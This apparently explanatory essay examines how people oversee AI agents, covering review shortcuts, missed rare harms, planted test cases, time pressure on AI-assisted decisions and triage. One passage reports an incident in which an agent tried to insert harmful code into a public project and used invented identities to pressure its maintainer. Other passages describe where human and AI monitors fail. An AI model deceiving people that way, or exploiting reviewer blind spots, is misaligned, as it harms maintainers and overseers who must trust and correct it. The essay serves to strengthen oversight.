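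Finally, some developers trusted the agent in areas they did not know well. One had released a feature in a programming language that they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but reading every line is a weak check if the reader would not recognise a bad one. This shortcut fails the second condition because the reviewer has had no chance to learn the cues. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents make different mistakes, but Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI systems used as monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they check.

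An agent can even invent people who agree with it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of several AI models with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code had opened it in an isolated environment, which gave evidence that did not depend on the agent. Reuters (2026) reports that a student who had warned about the code began to doubt himself when two accounts contradicted him, then checked again and stood by his warning. Refusing would also do little harm, because the project could carry on without the change. AISI concedes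 that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance, and a single refusal can't show how often maintainers would resist.

The interviews are limited evidence about other overseers. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The study recorded what developers said they did but did not measure how many errors developers missed by using each shortcut. Most of the tasks were also small. An overseer of a long-running agent has more to review and would probably feel a greater need for shortcuts.

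### Rare harm, late results and new models

Even a careful reviewer gets little practice at recognising serious harm. If 2 in every 1,000 requests are harmful, a reviewer who handles 50 requests a day will see a harmful one about every ten working days, or about 25 a year. These will be of different kinds, and the reviewer will not find out about all of them, whereas the nurses had many sick infants to learn from.

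Some results also arrive too late for reviewers to learn from them. A developer who approves code that does not run finds out the same day, but a security hole may stay unnoticed for a year, by which time the developer has forgotten what the code looked like and why it seemed acceptable. Kahneman and Klein describe this problem among financial professionals and intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and very little on long-term ones. Success with short-term judgements makes them overconfident about long-term ones. A reviewer who is good at catching ordinary bugs could easily become overconfident about security in the same way.

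Meanwhile, the agent changes. One of the developers relied on a sense of what an agent usually gets wrong and what it almost always gets right, which is real knowledge, but only of a particular model. If the company switches models every four months, the reviewer in the example above will meet only about eight harmful requests from each. A cue may also remain visible after it stops being informative. If the old model's untidy code often contained errors, and the new model's code is always tidy but still sometimes wrong, the tidiness will reassure the reviewer for no good reason.

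Cues that do not depend on the model should stay reliable much longer than a reviewer's feeling that a particular agent seems to know what it is doing. For example, a command that deletes the only copy of a database is dangerous whichever agent proposes it, and a reviewer can learn to recognise such commands from past accidents or practice cases.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

Long runs of harmless cases also change how people search. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues first measured this in the 2000s. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when Wolfe's team cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe a leading explanation, which is that people who seldom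 find anything stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they say they have found something. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found the effect in radiologists and airport security officers.

A second opinion helps less than one might hope, because the same conditions push everyone towards the same mistake. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. Taking the majority answer of seven students made the miss rate slightly worse. The reason is simple arithmetic. If each person is right with probability p, and they err independently, a majority of three is right with probability

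p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

A majority vote is more likely to be right than an individual only if each person is right more than half the time. Adding people who are usually wrong makes the group more reliably wrong. When 25% of the cells were cancerous, individuals did better and the majority vote helped.

Feedback can make the problem worse, which complicates Kahneman and Klein's second condition. Caruso and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people who were told after every case whether they had been right often became more reluctant to report a rare target. In one study of road hazards, this effect appeared only when people received feedback. This is probably because nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn that targets are rare and get little practice at recognising one. An overseer who hears each day that 50 approvals were fine is in much the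 same position.

These experiments used letters, cells and pictures. Reading an agent's commands is a different task, so the exact miss rates may not carry over. But overseers work under the same conditions that cause misses in the laboratory, since harm is rare and "approve" is almost always the right answer.

### Planting known cases

Airports deal with the problem through threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of real bags. Security officers learn immediately when they have caught a fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that many countries require the system and that it also identifies officers who detect too few threats.

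Laboratory tests suggest that planted cases can improve detection as well as measure it. Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one remedy raised detection, a burst of searches in which targets were common and people received feedback, and it also raised false alarms.

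Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compared such a burst with planted cases scattered through the work. They asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback raised the share of real targets the students found, by about the same amount in both arrangements. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also took about a quarter of a second longer to decide that a display held no target.

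In a later experiment the students looked for both a T and an O, and the planted cases helped them mainly with the letter that was planted more often. Eye tracking showed that this was because the students looked more readily at items resembling the planted targets, not because they inspected more items. A company that planted only crude attempts to delete files would therefore prepare its reviewers to catch those, and perhaps little else.

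Epping and colleagues tested the idea outside the laboratory, with 290 people who competed for prizes by labelling blood cells on a commercial app. The participants received feedback on a third of the images. Among the rest, 20% of the cells were always cancerous. When 20% of the cells in the feedback images were cancerous too, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. When the researchers raised the share in the feedback images to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Under the expected-loss rule, that change is worthwhile if an undetected harm is far worse than an unnecessary refusal.

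The known answers had another use. About half the participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and the researchers used the feedback images to correct these estimates with the formula

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β.

Here p is the stated probability, f is the corrected one, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the known answers. The researchers corrected each person's estimates, averaged those of nine people for each image, and then corrected the average. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, this group method missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and had a false alarm rate of about 3%. Nine people voting yes or no missed 28%. Correcting only the individual estimates made the results worse, with people missing almost 60%, so the method offers little to a lone overseer.

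*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases to screening detected no more than having two people read each scan. Hospitals that already pay for a second reader may therefore gain nothing by switching to planted cases, although they might still help a reader who works alone.

### Testing the people who review agents

Apollo Research, where Pistillo and his colleagues work, inserted failures of varying severity into real records of agents' work to see what automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss. Pistillo and his colleagues know of no comparable test, run or published, of the people who review what those systems pass on to them. At Anthropic, these people read about 50 records a week out of the roughly 100,000 that the company's monitors flag. Pistillo and his colleagues propose that companies plant flaws across all their agents' work and report the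 share that both the software and the people miss. They expect such tests to make reviewers look somewhat better than they are, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

Planting enough cases to sharpen a reviewer's attention would take a lot of work. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, planted cases scattered among the displays raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. If 2 in 1,000 requests are harmful, a company would have to add about 330 planted ones to every 1,000 real ones to reach 25%. It would also have to make sure that planted actions never run, even if a reviewer approves them.

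Measuring how much a reviewer catches takes far fewer cases. In the first worked example, with a loss of 300, a check had to catch at least 84% of harmful actions to be better than refusing everything. A reviewer who catches 45 of 50 planted flaws appears to pass, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. Catching 180 of 200 is enough, because it narrows the range to 85% to 93%, all of which is above 84%. The reviewer would have to go through about 100,000 requests to see 200 harmful actions in ordinary work, and the company would probably have replaced the agent long before then.

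## What time pressure does to people who take AI advice

A reviewer who catches 90% of planted flaws when unhurried may catch fewer when an agent needs an answer within a minute. Several experiments have tested how time pressure affects people who receive AI advice, and most found that it makes them rely on the advice more. It is less clear how much harm this does, because good advice also protects people from the effects of hurrying.

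### Aliens, tumour cells and hotel reviews

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people recruited online to choose medicines for sick aliens. Participants could work out the best medicine for each alien from a list of symptoms and a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others saw it only after answering and could then change their answer. A 60-second countdown for each puzzle created the time pressure, though people could still answer after it ran out.

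In the first experiment, 159 people worked with the timer on and off in alternating five-minute blocks. The researchers expected that people who saw the advice first would follow more bad advice when the timer was on. The rate rose only from 51% to 56%, a difference that chance could easily produce. People who had worked with the timer also kept hurrying after it disappeared, which made the timed and untimed blocks harder to compare. So in a second experiment, 316 people worked either entirely with the timer or entirely without it.

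| | Score without → with timer | Seconds per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

This time, people who saw the advice first clearly followed more bad advice under time pressure. Yet their scores barely fell, while people without AI lost 15 points. The AI alone would have scored 0.70, so a hurried person gained by listening to it. The scoring was also lenient, because half of the "bad" advice was a second-best medicine that still earned half a point. If those medicines had killed the patient, the same behaviour would have looked much worse.

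Specialists showed a smaller effect. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts did it again with estimates from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half the images. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown, and the picture blurred before it ended. If I is the expert's first estimate, A the AI's and F the final one, reliance is

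|F − I| / (|F − I| + |F − A|).

The reliance score is 0 for an expert who keeps the first estimate and 1 for one who adopts the AI's. The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. However, the formula counts any change from the first estimate as reliance, even a change away from the AI's answer. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one day to the next, so some of the rise could have occurred even if no one paid more attention to the AI.

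*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, counted the cases in which an expert had correctly placed a sample above or below 25% tumour cells, a threshold that matters for genetic testing, and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. These errors averaged 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. Across all the images, the AI's help made the experts more accurate.

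In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task people can hardly do. Participants answered first and then saw advice that was wrong half the time. In one condition, a correct answer earned 50 cents only if it came within 30 seconds. Accuracy fell slightly. People averaged 20 seconds, compared with 30 when they had no time limit, so many hurried more than they needed to.

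In the group whose advice came with a written explanation, time pressure made people less likely to use good advice to correct a mistake, and less likely to stand by a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. This looks more like careless judgement than extra trust, which would have led them to accept more right advice as well as more wrong advice. ChatGPT had written the explanations and could produce an argument for either verdict on the same review.

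Slowing down did not help much either. When participants stood to lose 80 cents for each wrong answer, they took 40% longer over their first answers, but accuracy changed little. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who deliberated longer were better at keeping their own correct answers but also rejected more good advice.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants said whether the two faces belonged to the same person. They then saw the answer from a facial recognition system, which the researchers had truthfully described as 92.3% accurate, and gave a final answer. Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of the pairs they had seen for 2 seconds and 14.8% of those they had seen for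 10 seconds.

The system's help raised average accuracy from 65% to 79%, far below what people would have achieved by always agreeing with it. On the pairs that the system got wrong, its verdict made people less accurate at every speed. The relative drop was 44% after 2 seconds and 31% after 10, but the difference between these drops was not statistically significant. There were only two such pairs at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

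In Shaw and Nave (2026), *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 1,372 people answered trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem across three experiments. Some could use a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered their accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. The second experiment added time pressure, which made people less accurate. The chatbot made up for some of that loss when it was right, and still lowered accuracy when it was wrong.

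*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the work agents do. Forty freelance developers had either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. An AI model estimated from screen recordings how many steps each developer would have needed without the tools. The tools saved an estimated 45% of the steps in the one-hour group and 31% in the four-hour group. Developers in the one-hour group also rejected the AI's output less often and reused it directly in 25.6% of their interactions with it, compared with 11.9% in the four-hour group.

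These figures are only indirect evidence of weaker checking, because the researchers tested how well developers understood their finished code, not how many of the AI's mistakes they had let through. The researchers also assumed that time pressure increases reliance, since they designed the experiment to validate their new measure. Simpler measures, such as the share of code written by AI, showed no significant difference.

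Experiments have also had people approve agents' actions, but to study other questions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared four approval screens by having 80 volunteers each approve or deny 12 actions. It measured decision time but did not vary it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared approving every action with automated review and with rules that users wrote in advance. The evidence on how deadlines affect people who work with agents is mostly self-reported. People interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that when time was short, they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced the result.

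### Why hurried people follow the machine

At least three explanations fit the general pattern, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What time pressure does | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Less search | People look at less evidence before they agree | Record which evidence they open |
| Anchoring | People start from the AI's answer and have less time to move away from it | Show the advice only after they have answered |
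| Rational reliance | People's own answers get worse, so a good machine's advice is worth more | Vary the machine's accuracy and tell people what it is |

The face-matching experiment comes close to isolating rational reliance. Participants gave their first answer before they saw the system's, so the system could not anchor it. The faces were gone by then, so participants could not check the system's answer. They still changed their answers more often when they had only a short look at the faces. Hua and colleagues attribute this to the first answers, which were worse under time pressure and so disagreed with the system more often.

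Following the system was also sensible. Suppose a person is right with probability a and a machine with probability m, and they err independently. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the machine is right with probability

m(1 − a) / (m(1 − a) + a(1 − m)).

If a person is right 65% of the time and an AI is right 92.3% of the time, the AI is right in about 87% of the cases where they disagree, assuming two possible answers and independent errors. That percentage rises as the person's accuracy falls, so a hurried person should defer to the AI more often.

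In the alien puzzles, it mattered under time pressure whether people saw the advice before or after answering, as anchoring predicts. But people who have to answer first also have to read the rules, so the same result could arise because people who see the advice first search less. Hua and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an automated aid searched X-rays less when time was short. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary both the order and the machine's accuracy, and record what people looked at.

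An organisation needs to know which explanation is right, because the remedies differ. Putting the key evidence on the approval screen would help people who search too little, and delaying the recommendation would help people who anchor on it. Neither would change much for someone who has correctly noticed that the agent is nearly always right. If 998 of 1,000 requests are harmless, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time but misses both harmful ones. The formula above treats all errors as equally bad, whereas the expected-loss rule gives most weight to those two requests.

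### Answering before seeing the advice

The best-tested remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In the second alien experiment, this cut the share of bad advice that hurried people followed from 59% to 44%. It also added 14 seconds per puzzle, about a third more time, and left accuracy much the same. At the average speeds and scores, someone who saw the advice first would earn about 65 points an hour, compared with about 50 for someone who answered first. Showing the advice first is therefore better for routine work where errors do little harm.

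Answering first is easier to justify when a single error could do serious harm. Suppose, generously, that the same percentages applied to harmful requests from an agent, and that 2 in 1,000 requests were harmful. Answering first would then stop one additional harmful action in about 3,300 requests. At 14 seconds per request, that would take a reviewer about 13 hours, which is worthwhile if the action would have destroyed a database but not if it would have misnamed a file. A company could therefore reserve the procedure for actions that nobody can undo.

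Answering before seeing the AI's advice could also be reserved for certain people. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants by how often they followed bad advice. Under time pressure, answering first raised the score of those who followed it more often from 55% to 70% on hard puzzles, but did not raise their score on easy ones. The more sceptical group gained little on either. This was an exploratory analysis of a few dozen people who received different kinds of help in random order, so the exact gain is uncertain.

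People's habits were stable enough that the advice they followed in the first ten minutes predicted what they would do in the next ten. Personality questionnaires predicted it poorly, but Shaw and Nave found that people deferred to the chatbot more if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on reasoning ability. The more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. A company that already plants known flaws in its agents' requests can measure reliance more directly by seeing who approves them.

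People who answer before seeing an AI's advice can still be swayed by it. The people who matched faces all answered first, and many abandoned correct answers when the system was wrong. They did this mostly when they were unsure. When they had called their first answer a guess, they switched to the system's wrong verdict in 33% of cases, compared with 6.7% when they had said "definitely". Answering first can also make people stubborn. Swaroop and colleagues cite research by Cao and others in which people with less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually relied on it less, and some of that advice would have been good.

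The procedure also has to change for an agent, because the overseer can't judge a proposed command without seeing it. In the nearest equivalent, the overseer looks at the command and the raw evidence and records a verdict before reading the agent's reasons. The alien experiment did not test that arrangement.

### From puzzles to agents' actions

Researchers can't calculate how often people rely on wrong advice until they agree on which advice was wrong. They know the answer to a puzzle, but agents' work often has no known answer, even in a laboratory. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people judged whether an agent had completed its tasks correctly. While the study was running, the researchers realised that "insufficient" was a reasonable verdict on several of the tasks.

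Mitchell and colleagues point out that an overseer approving an action has to keep track of the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done, and foresee what may follow. An action that is harmless by itself can complete a harmful sequence. Time pressure could do more damage here than in the puzzles, because the overseer has more checks to skip than someone checking one answer.

The AI in these experiments also made errors far more often than agents make harmful requests. It gave bad advice on 40% of the alien puzzles and half of the hotel reviews, so participants had good reason to stay alert. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, so we can infer little from the experiments' percentages about how many harmful actions a hurried overseer would approve.

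The effect of the countdown itself may generalize better. People who saw a countdown rushed even when they had time left, and some kept rushing after the countdown was removed. An approval screen should therefore show a countdown only if there is a real deadline, along with what will happen when time runs out.

The participants who solved puzzles, estimated tumour cells, judged reviews or matched faces also had to give an answer every time. But an overseer can hold an action, approve a smaller version or pass the decision to someone else. These experiments therefore cannot show whether people under time pressure would use those options more or forget they have them.

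## How triage sorts patients before anyone is diagnosed

The first ambulance crew at a train crash may find fifty injured people and have no scanner, no blood tests and no time to examine anyone properly. If the crew treats whoever is nearest, someone further along the track may bleed to death. The crew therefore starts with triage, sorting patients by how urgently they need treatment. A responder checks a few signs, assigns a category and moves on. The system's designers have already decided, without time pressure, what each sign should mean, so the responder has much less to work out than the hurried people in the experiments on AI advice.

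### START, question by question

*METASTART* (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2021) describes Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment (START) as the most popular disaster triage system in the world. A fire department and a hospital in Newport Beach, California, introduced it in 1983. START has four categories: green for minor injuries, yellow for patients who can wait, red for those who need treatment immediately, and black for those who are dead or expected to die. The responder goes through a series of questions in order and stops as soon as an answer settles the category.

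| What the responder checks | Result |
|---|---|
| Can the person walk to a meeting point when told to? | Yes: green |
| Is the person breathing? If not, does opening the airway help? | Still not breathing: black. Starts breathing: red |
| Is the person taking more than 30 breaths a minute? | Yes: red |
| After pressure on a fingernail, does the colour take more than 2 seconds to return? | Yes: red |
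| Can the person follow a simple command, such as squeezing a hand? | No: red. Yes: yellow |

The fingernail test shows how well blood is circulating, and some versions of START replace it with a check for a pulse at the wrist.

Three invented patients show how the sorting works. A man with stomach pain walks to the meeting point, so he is green after one question. A woman with a broken thigh cannot walk, but she is yellow because she takes 24 breaths a minute, the colour returns to her fingernail in one second, and she squeezes the responder's hand. A second man has a severe head injury and starts breathing only when the responder tilts his head back, so he is red, and the responder moves on without checking anything else.

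None of the three has a diagnosis. The man with stomach pain may be bleeding internally, and START would not detect this while he can still walk.

### What SALT changes

SALT (Sort, Assess, Lifesaving interventions, Treatment/Transport) is a newer American system. The responder first tells everyone who can walk to go to a particular place, then tells the others to wave. The responder then assesses people individually, starting with those who did neither or who have an obvious threat to life, then those who waved, then those who walked. Walking therefore affects only the order in which patients are assessed, whereas in START it decides their category. The two commands are easy to give. *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance* reports that 264 of 282 participants gave both, though only about a third had any training in SALT.

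During the individual assessment, the responder first treats what can be treated quickly, such as heavy bleeding. The responder then checks for a pulse and for difficulty breathing, without counting breaths or seconds. SALT also has a fifth category, "expectant", for living patients who are unlikely to survive with the resources available.

The woman with the broken thigh could still wait. The man with stomach pain would be among the last assessed, but a missing pulse at the wrist would then move him to the most urgent group. The man with the head injury could be classed as immediate if several surgical teams were free and expectant if there were only one. Responders using SALT can therefore adjust to a shortage, but only if they can judge both the patient's chances of survival and what help is coming.

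### Two kinds of mistake

Undertriage means ranking a serious case too low, and overtriage means ranking a minor case too high. According to *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage*, the generally accepted targets in routine practice are undertriage below 5% and overtriage below 35%. The undertriage target is stricter because an undertriaged patient may wait until treatment can no longer help, whereas overtriage on an ordinary day wastes some staff time.

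There is some evidence for that danger. *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* reports that 19% of undertriaged patients died within 30 days, compared with 16% of correctly triaged ones. After adjustment for injury severity, the undertriaged patients' odds of dying were 2.3 times as high. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* cites a study in which 30% of undertriaged patients died, compared with 21% of correctly triaged ones, but none of the few undertriaged patients in its own sample died. The low ranking may not have caused the whole difference, because ambulance crews probably miss injuries that are also hard for hospitals to find.

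Error rates are easy to misread unless one knows which patients they are a share of. *Accuracy of Prehospital Triage of Adult Patients With Traumatic Injuries* gives these figures for Dutch ambulance services after an effort to improve their triage:

| | Ranked serious | Ranked less serious |
|---|---|---|
| Severely injured | 728 | 267 |
| Not severely injured | 8,039 | 31,277 |

The crews undertriaged 27% of the severely injured patients, far above the target, though the patients they undertriaged were only 0.7% of all patients. They overtriaged 20% of the patients without severe injuries, well within the 35% target for overtriage. But because severe injuries were rare, 92% of the patients they ranked as serious were not severely injured, and by that measure they missed the target by a wide margin.

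### How accurate START and SALT are

Franc and colleagues pooled 24 studies and found that people using START put 73% of patients in the correct category. Accuracy in individual studies ranged from 27% to 99%. In the 18 studies that reported errors, people overtriaged 14% of patients and undertriaged 10%. These are shares of all patients, so they can't be compared directly with the targets. Accuracy was lowest for yellow, at 66%, compared with 80% for red, 85% for black and 87% for green.

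SALT has no comparable pooled figure. Purwadi, Breaden and colleagues reviewed ten studies of the two systems in *The SALT and START Triage Systems for Classifying Patient Acuity Level* and reported ranges.

| | START | SALT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 44–94% | 70–83% |
| Undertriage | 3–20% | 8–23% |
| Overtriage | 2–53% | 2–22% |
| Seconds to apply | 70–72 | 78 |

Purwadi and colleagues conclude that SALT produces less overtriage and less undertriage, but the ranges they report show slightly less undertriage with START. SALT's narrower ranges are weak evidence that it is more consistent, since other studies fall outside them. Franc and colleagues cite one such study, in which only 52% of SALT decisions were correct. In *Development and validation of SALT Triage method*, a nurse without SALT training used it on 100 real patients and undertriaged 33.

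Most of the studies behind the 73% figure used simulated patients, and where they explained how the correct category was chosen, experts had usually chosen it. The figure therefore mainly shows how often people apply START as experts think they should. *Accuracy of prehospital triage systems for mass casualty incidents* (Marcussen, Bräuner and colleagues, 2022) tested the rules themselves against hospital records of which patients had received lifesaving treatment. START's red category included only 44% to 58% of those patients, depending on which studies were included, so a responder could follow START perfectly and still leave about half of the patients who need lifesaving treatment out of the red group.

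That result has weaknesses too. The records often lacked the signs that START depends on, so researchers used blood pressure in place of a wrist pulse. Nearly all the studies also assumed that no patient could walk. Still, the two reviews together suggest that better training can fix only part of the problem, because some dangerous injuries don't yet show in the signs that responders check.

### Whether overtriage costs lives

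In a mass-casualty incident, overtriage can harm other patients. Suppose there are six critical patients, six less serious ones and a single surgical team, which needs 10 minutes for each patient. The team treats everyone in the red group first, in random order, and then the yellow group. If the red group contains k critical patients and f less serious ones, and each takes t minutes, a critical patient in that group waits on average

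t(k + f − 1) / 2.

| How the responder sorted them | Average wait of the critical patients |
|---|---|
| All correctly | 25 minutes |
| One less serious patient ranked red | 30 minutes |
| One critical patient ranked yellow | 30 minutes, but 80 for the patient ranked yellow |
| All six less serious patients ranked red | 55 minutes |

One case of overtriage adds as much to the average delay as one case of undertriage, but undertriage puts the whole delay on one patient, who may well die. This supports tolerating more overtriage. However, the small delays from overtriage add up, and sorting achieves nothing if responders rank everyone red. If six surgical teams were waiting, a few unnecessary reds would hardly matter. The right amount of overtriage therefore depends on how much capacity is available.

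Surgeons have long cited terrorist bombings as evidence that overtriage kills, because critically injured survivors died more often after bombings with more overtriage. *Prehospital Trauma Care in Disasters and Other Mass Casualty Incidents* attributes the link, as the table does, to scarce resources going to people who do not need them. But a worse bombing could both confuse responders more, leading to more overtriage, and cause deadlier injuries. About 29% of terrorist blast victims are severely injured, compared with 10% of other trauma patients.

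The definition of "critical" can also create the pattern by itself. Suppose responders rank 20 people as urgent, 10 of them are critical, and 2 of those 10 die. Overtriage is 50% and mortality among the critical patients is 20%. If a second researcher counts only the five worst cases as critical, including the two who died, overtriage becomes 75% and mortality 40%, although nobody's treatment has changed. Overtriage and mortality could therefore correlate strongly across bombings studied by different teams even if overtriage did no harm. The claim is plausible because the queue works as described, but comparisons between bombings cannot show how many deaths overtriage causes. Stronger evidence would show that critical patients at the same incident waited longer because of overtriage, and died because they waited.

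### Objections to sorting by protocol

Responders may not use a triage protocol in a real emergency. In a 2018 survey, American emergency medical workers were more likely to report using one in drills than in real incidents. In *Accuracy of triage systems for mass casualty incidents in live simulations* (2023), Marcussen's team suspects that real stress also causes more errors than drills reveal, especially with complicated systems. Drills also omit the slow work of measuring vital signs, because actors cannot fake a weak pulse and organisers supply the readings instead.

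Defenders can reply that this calls for short protocols and regular practice. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a German guideline (Suda, Franke and colleagues, 2025), found no triage system superior in all respects and recommends training with whichever one a service has adopted. In a study it reviewed, emergency workers sorted 84% of cases correctly after a course, 77% about a year later and 86% after a refresher, though only 19 people took the last test. If responders would otherwise improvise, the protocol should be compared with improvisation, which nobody has measured well in real incidents.

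The categories also predict outcomes imperfectly. Suda and colleagues cite a study that applied START to the records of 530,695 trauma patients. Given a randomly chosen patient who died and another who survived, START ranks the one who died as worse off about 85% of the time, counting ties as half. About 10% of the patients whom START and most of the other systems would have classed as beyond saving survived, though they had the full resources of a hospital. *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity* used the records of 105 earthquake victims to test how well START predicted who could go home. START scored 0.71 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

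Guessing is a fair comparison, since a crew with no system would treat people roughly in the order it found them. Adding a question might not improve the ranking much. When researchers moved patients over 75 from green to yellow, START's score for predicting deaths rose only from 0.846 to 0.858.

A third objection is that experienced clinicians do better without a flowchart. At the trauma centre mentioned earlier, anaesthetists undertriaged 2% of the patients they brought in and overtriaged 35%, while paramedics undertriaged 17% and overtriaged 66%. But the anaesthetists' patients generally had much worse injuries, which are easier to recognise. These were also routine emergencies. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, years of them should build skill at recognising serious injuries, but hardly anyone gets much practice at dividing one surgical team among fifty patients. Franc and colleagues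 add that disasters often force people who don't normally do triage to do it. An experienced surgeon may also save more lives by operating while someone else sorts patients.

### Sorting again as conditions change

A patient's triage category can change. Twenty minutes after the crash, the man with stomach pain can no longer stand, and his fingernail takes four seconds to regain its colour after it is pressed, so he is now red. If three more surgical teams arrive, a responder using SALT might move the man with the head injury from expectant to immediate, even though his condition hasn't changed. Sorting patients again also gives responders a chance to catch mistakes in the first sort.

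The evidence for repeated triage is thin. *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters* (Shaltout, Elbadri and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Zakeri and others which found that a second triage in hospital corrected a significant share of the errors made at the scene. If one sort catches 58% of critical patients and a second independently catches 58% of the rest, the two together catch 82%. But a responder who asks the same questions a minute later will miss mostly the same people. The second sort adds more if patients' conditions have had time to change, or if someone with more skill or better equipment does it.

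Crowding is another reason to reassess patients, especially those in the lowest category. McGlynn, Claudius and colleagues, in *Tabletop Application of SALT Triage to 10, 100, and 1000 Pediatric Victims*, found that as the number of victims grew, raters agreed less about the categories and labelled a larger share of the children as having minor injuries. The expectant group remained stable, even though it is the one that SALT's rules tie to available resources. So the raters seem to have responded to the crowd by judging the children to be less badly hurt.

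### When the experts disagree

Some triage decisions have no correct answer, even with a better protocol. For example, a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft may be equally badly hurt. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment to study whether AI could make such decisions the way trusted people would (DARPA, 2022). The programme's manager, Matt Turek, calls a decision difficult if it has no correct answer and even trusted experts disagree about it (DARPA, 2023). The people deciding are also short of time, unsure of the facts and torn between conflicting values.

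Researchers in the programme measure a person's priorities and then adjust an AI to share them. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents a set of triage dilemmas in which each answer reflects a high or low level of an attribute such as fairness or risk aversion. In a demonstration in *ALIGN* (2025), a model with a high setting for "moral desert" first treated the person who had tried to stop a thief.

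*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) reports results from 64 military medical staff. The researchers measured four tendencies: to favour patients who were not to blame, to favour one's own unit, to protect oneself, and to search for more casualties rather than stay with the current ones. Participants then rated their trust in AI decision-makers that matched their own priorities to different degrees. A closer match went with more trust, but the correlation was only about 0.22 and explained roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings. When participants had to choose between an AI adjusted to match them and an unadjusted one, they delegated to the adjusted AI in 85% of cases. The two results are compatible because a forced choice shows which AI a person prefers, not how much they trust either.

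British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025. They learned only afterwards that they had been judging an AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026), from the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl. The account gives no results. In the United States, the programme has moved on to cybersecurity, which is closer to the work of an engineer overseeing an agent. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by the programme contractor Kitware, gives the aim as raising the share of decisions that people delegate to AI from 60% to 85%.

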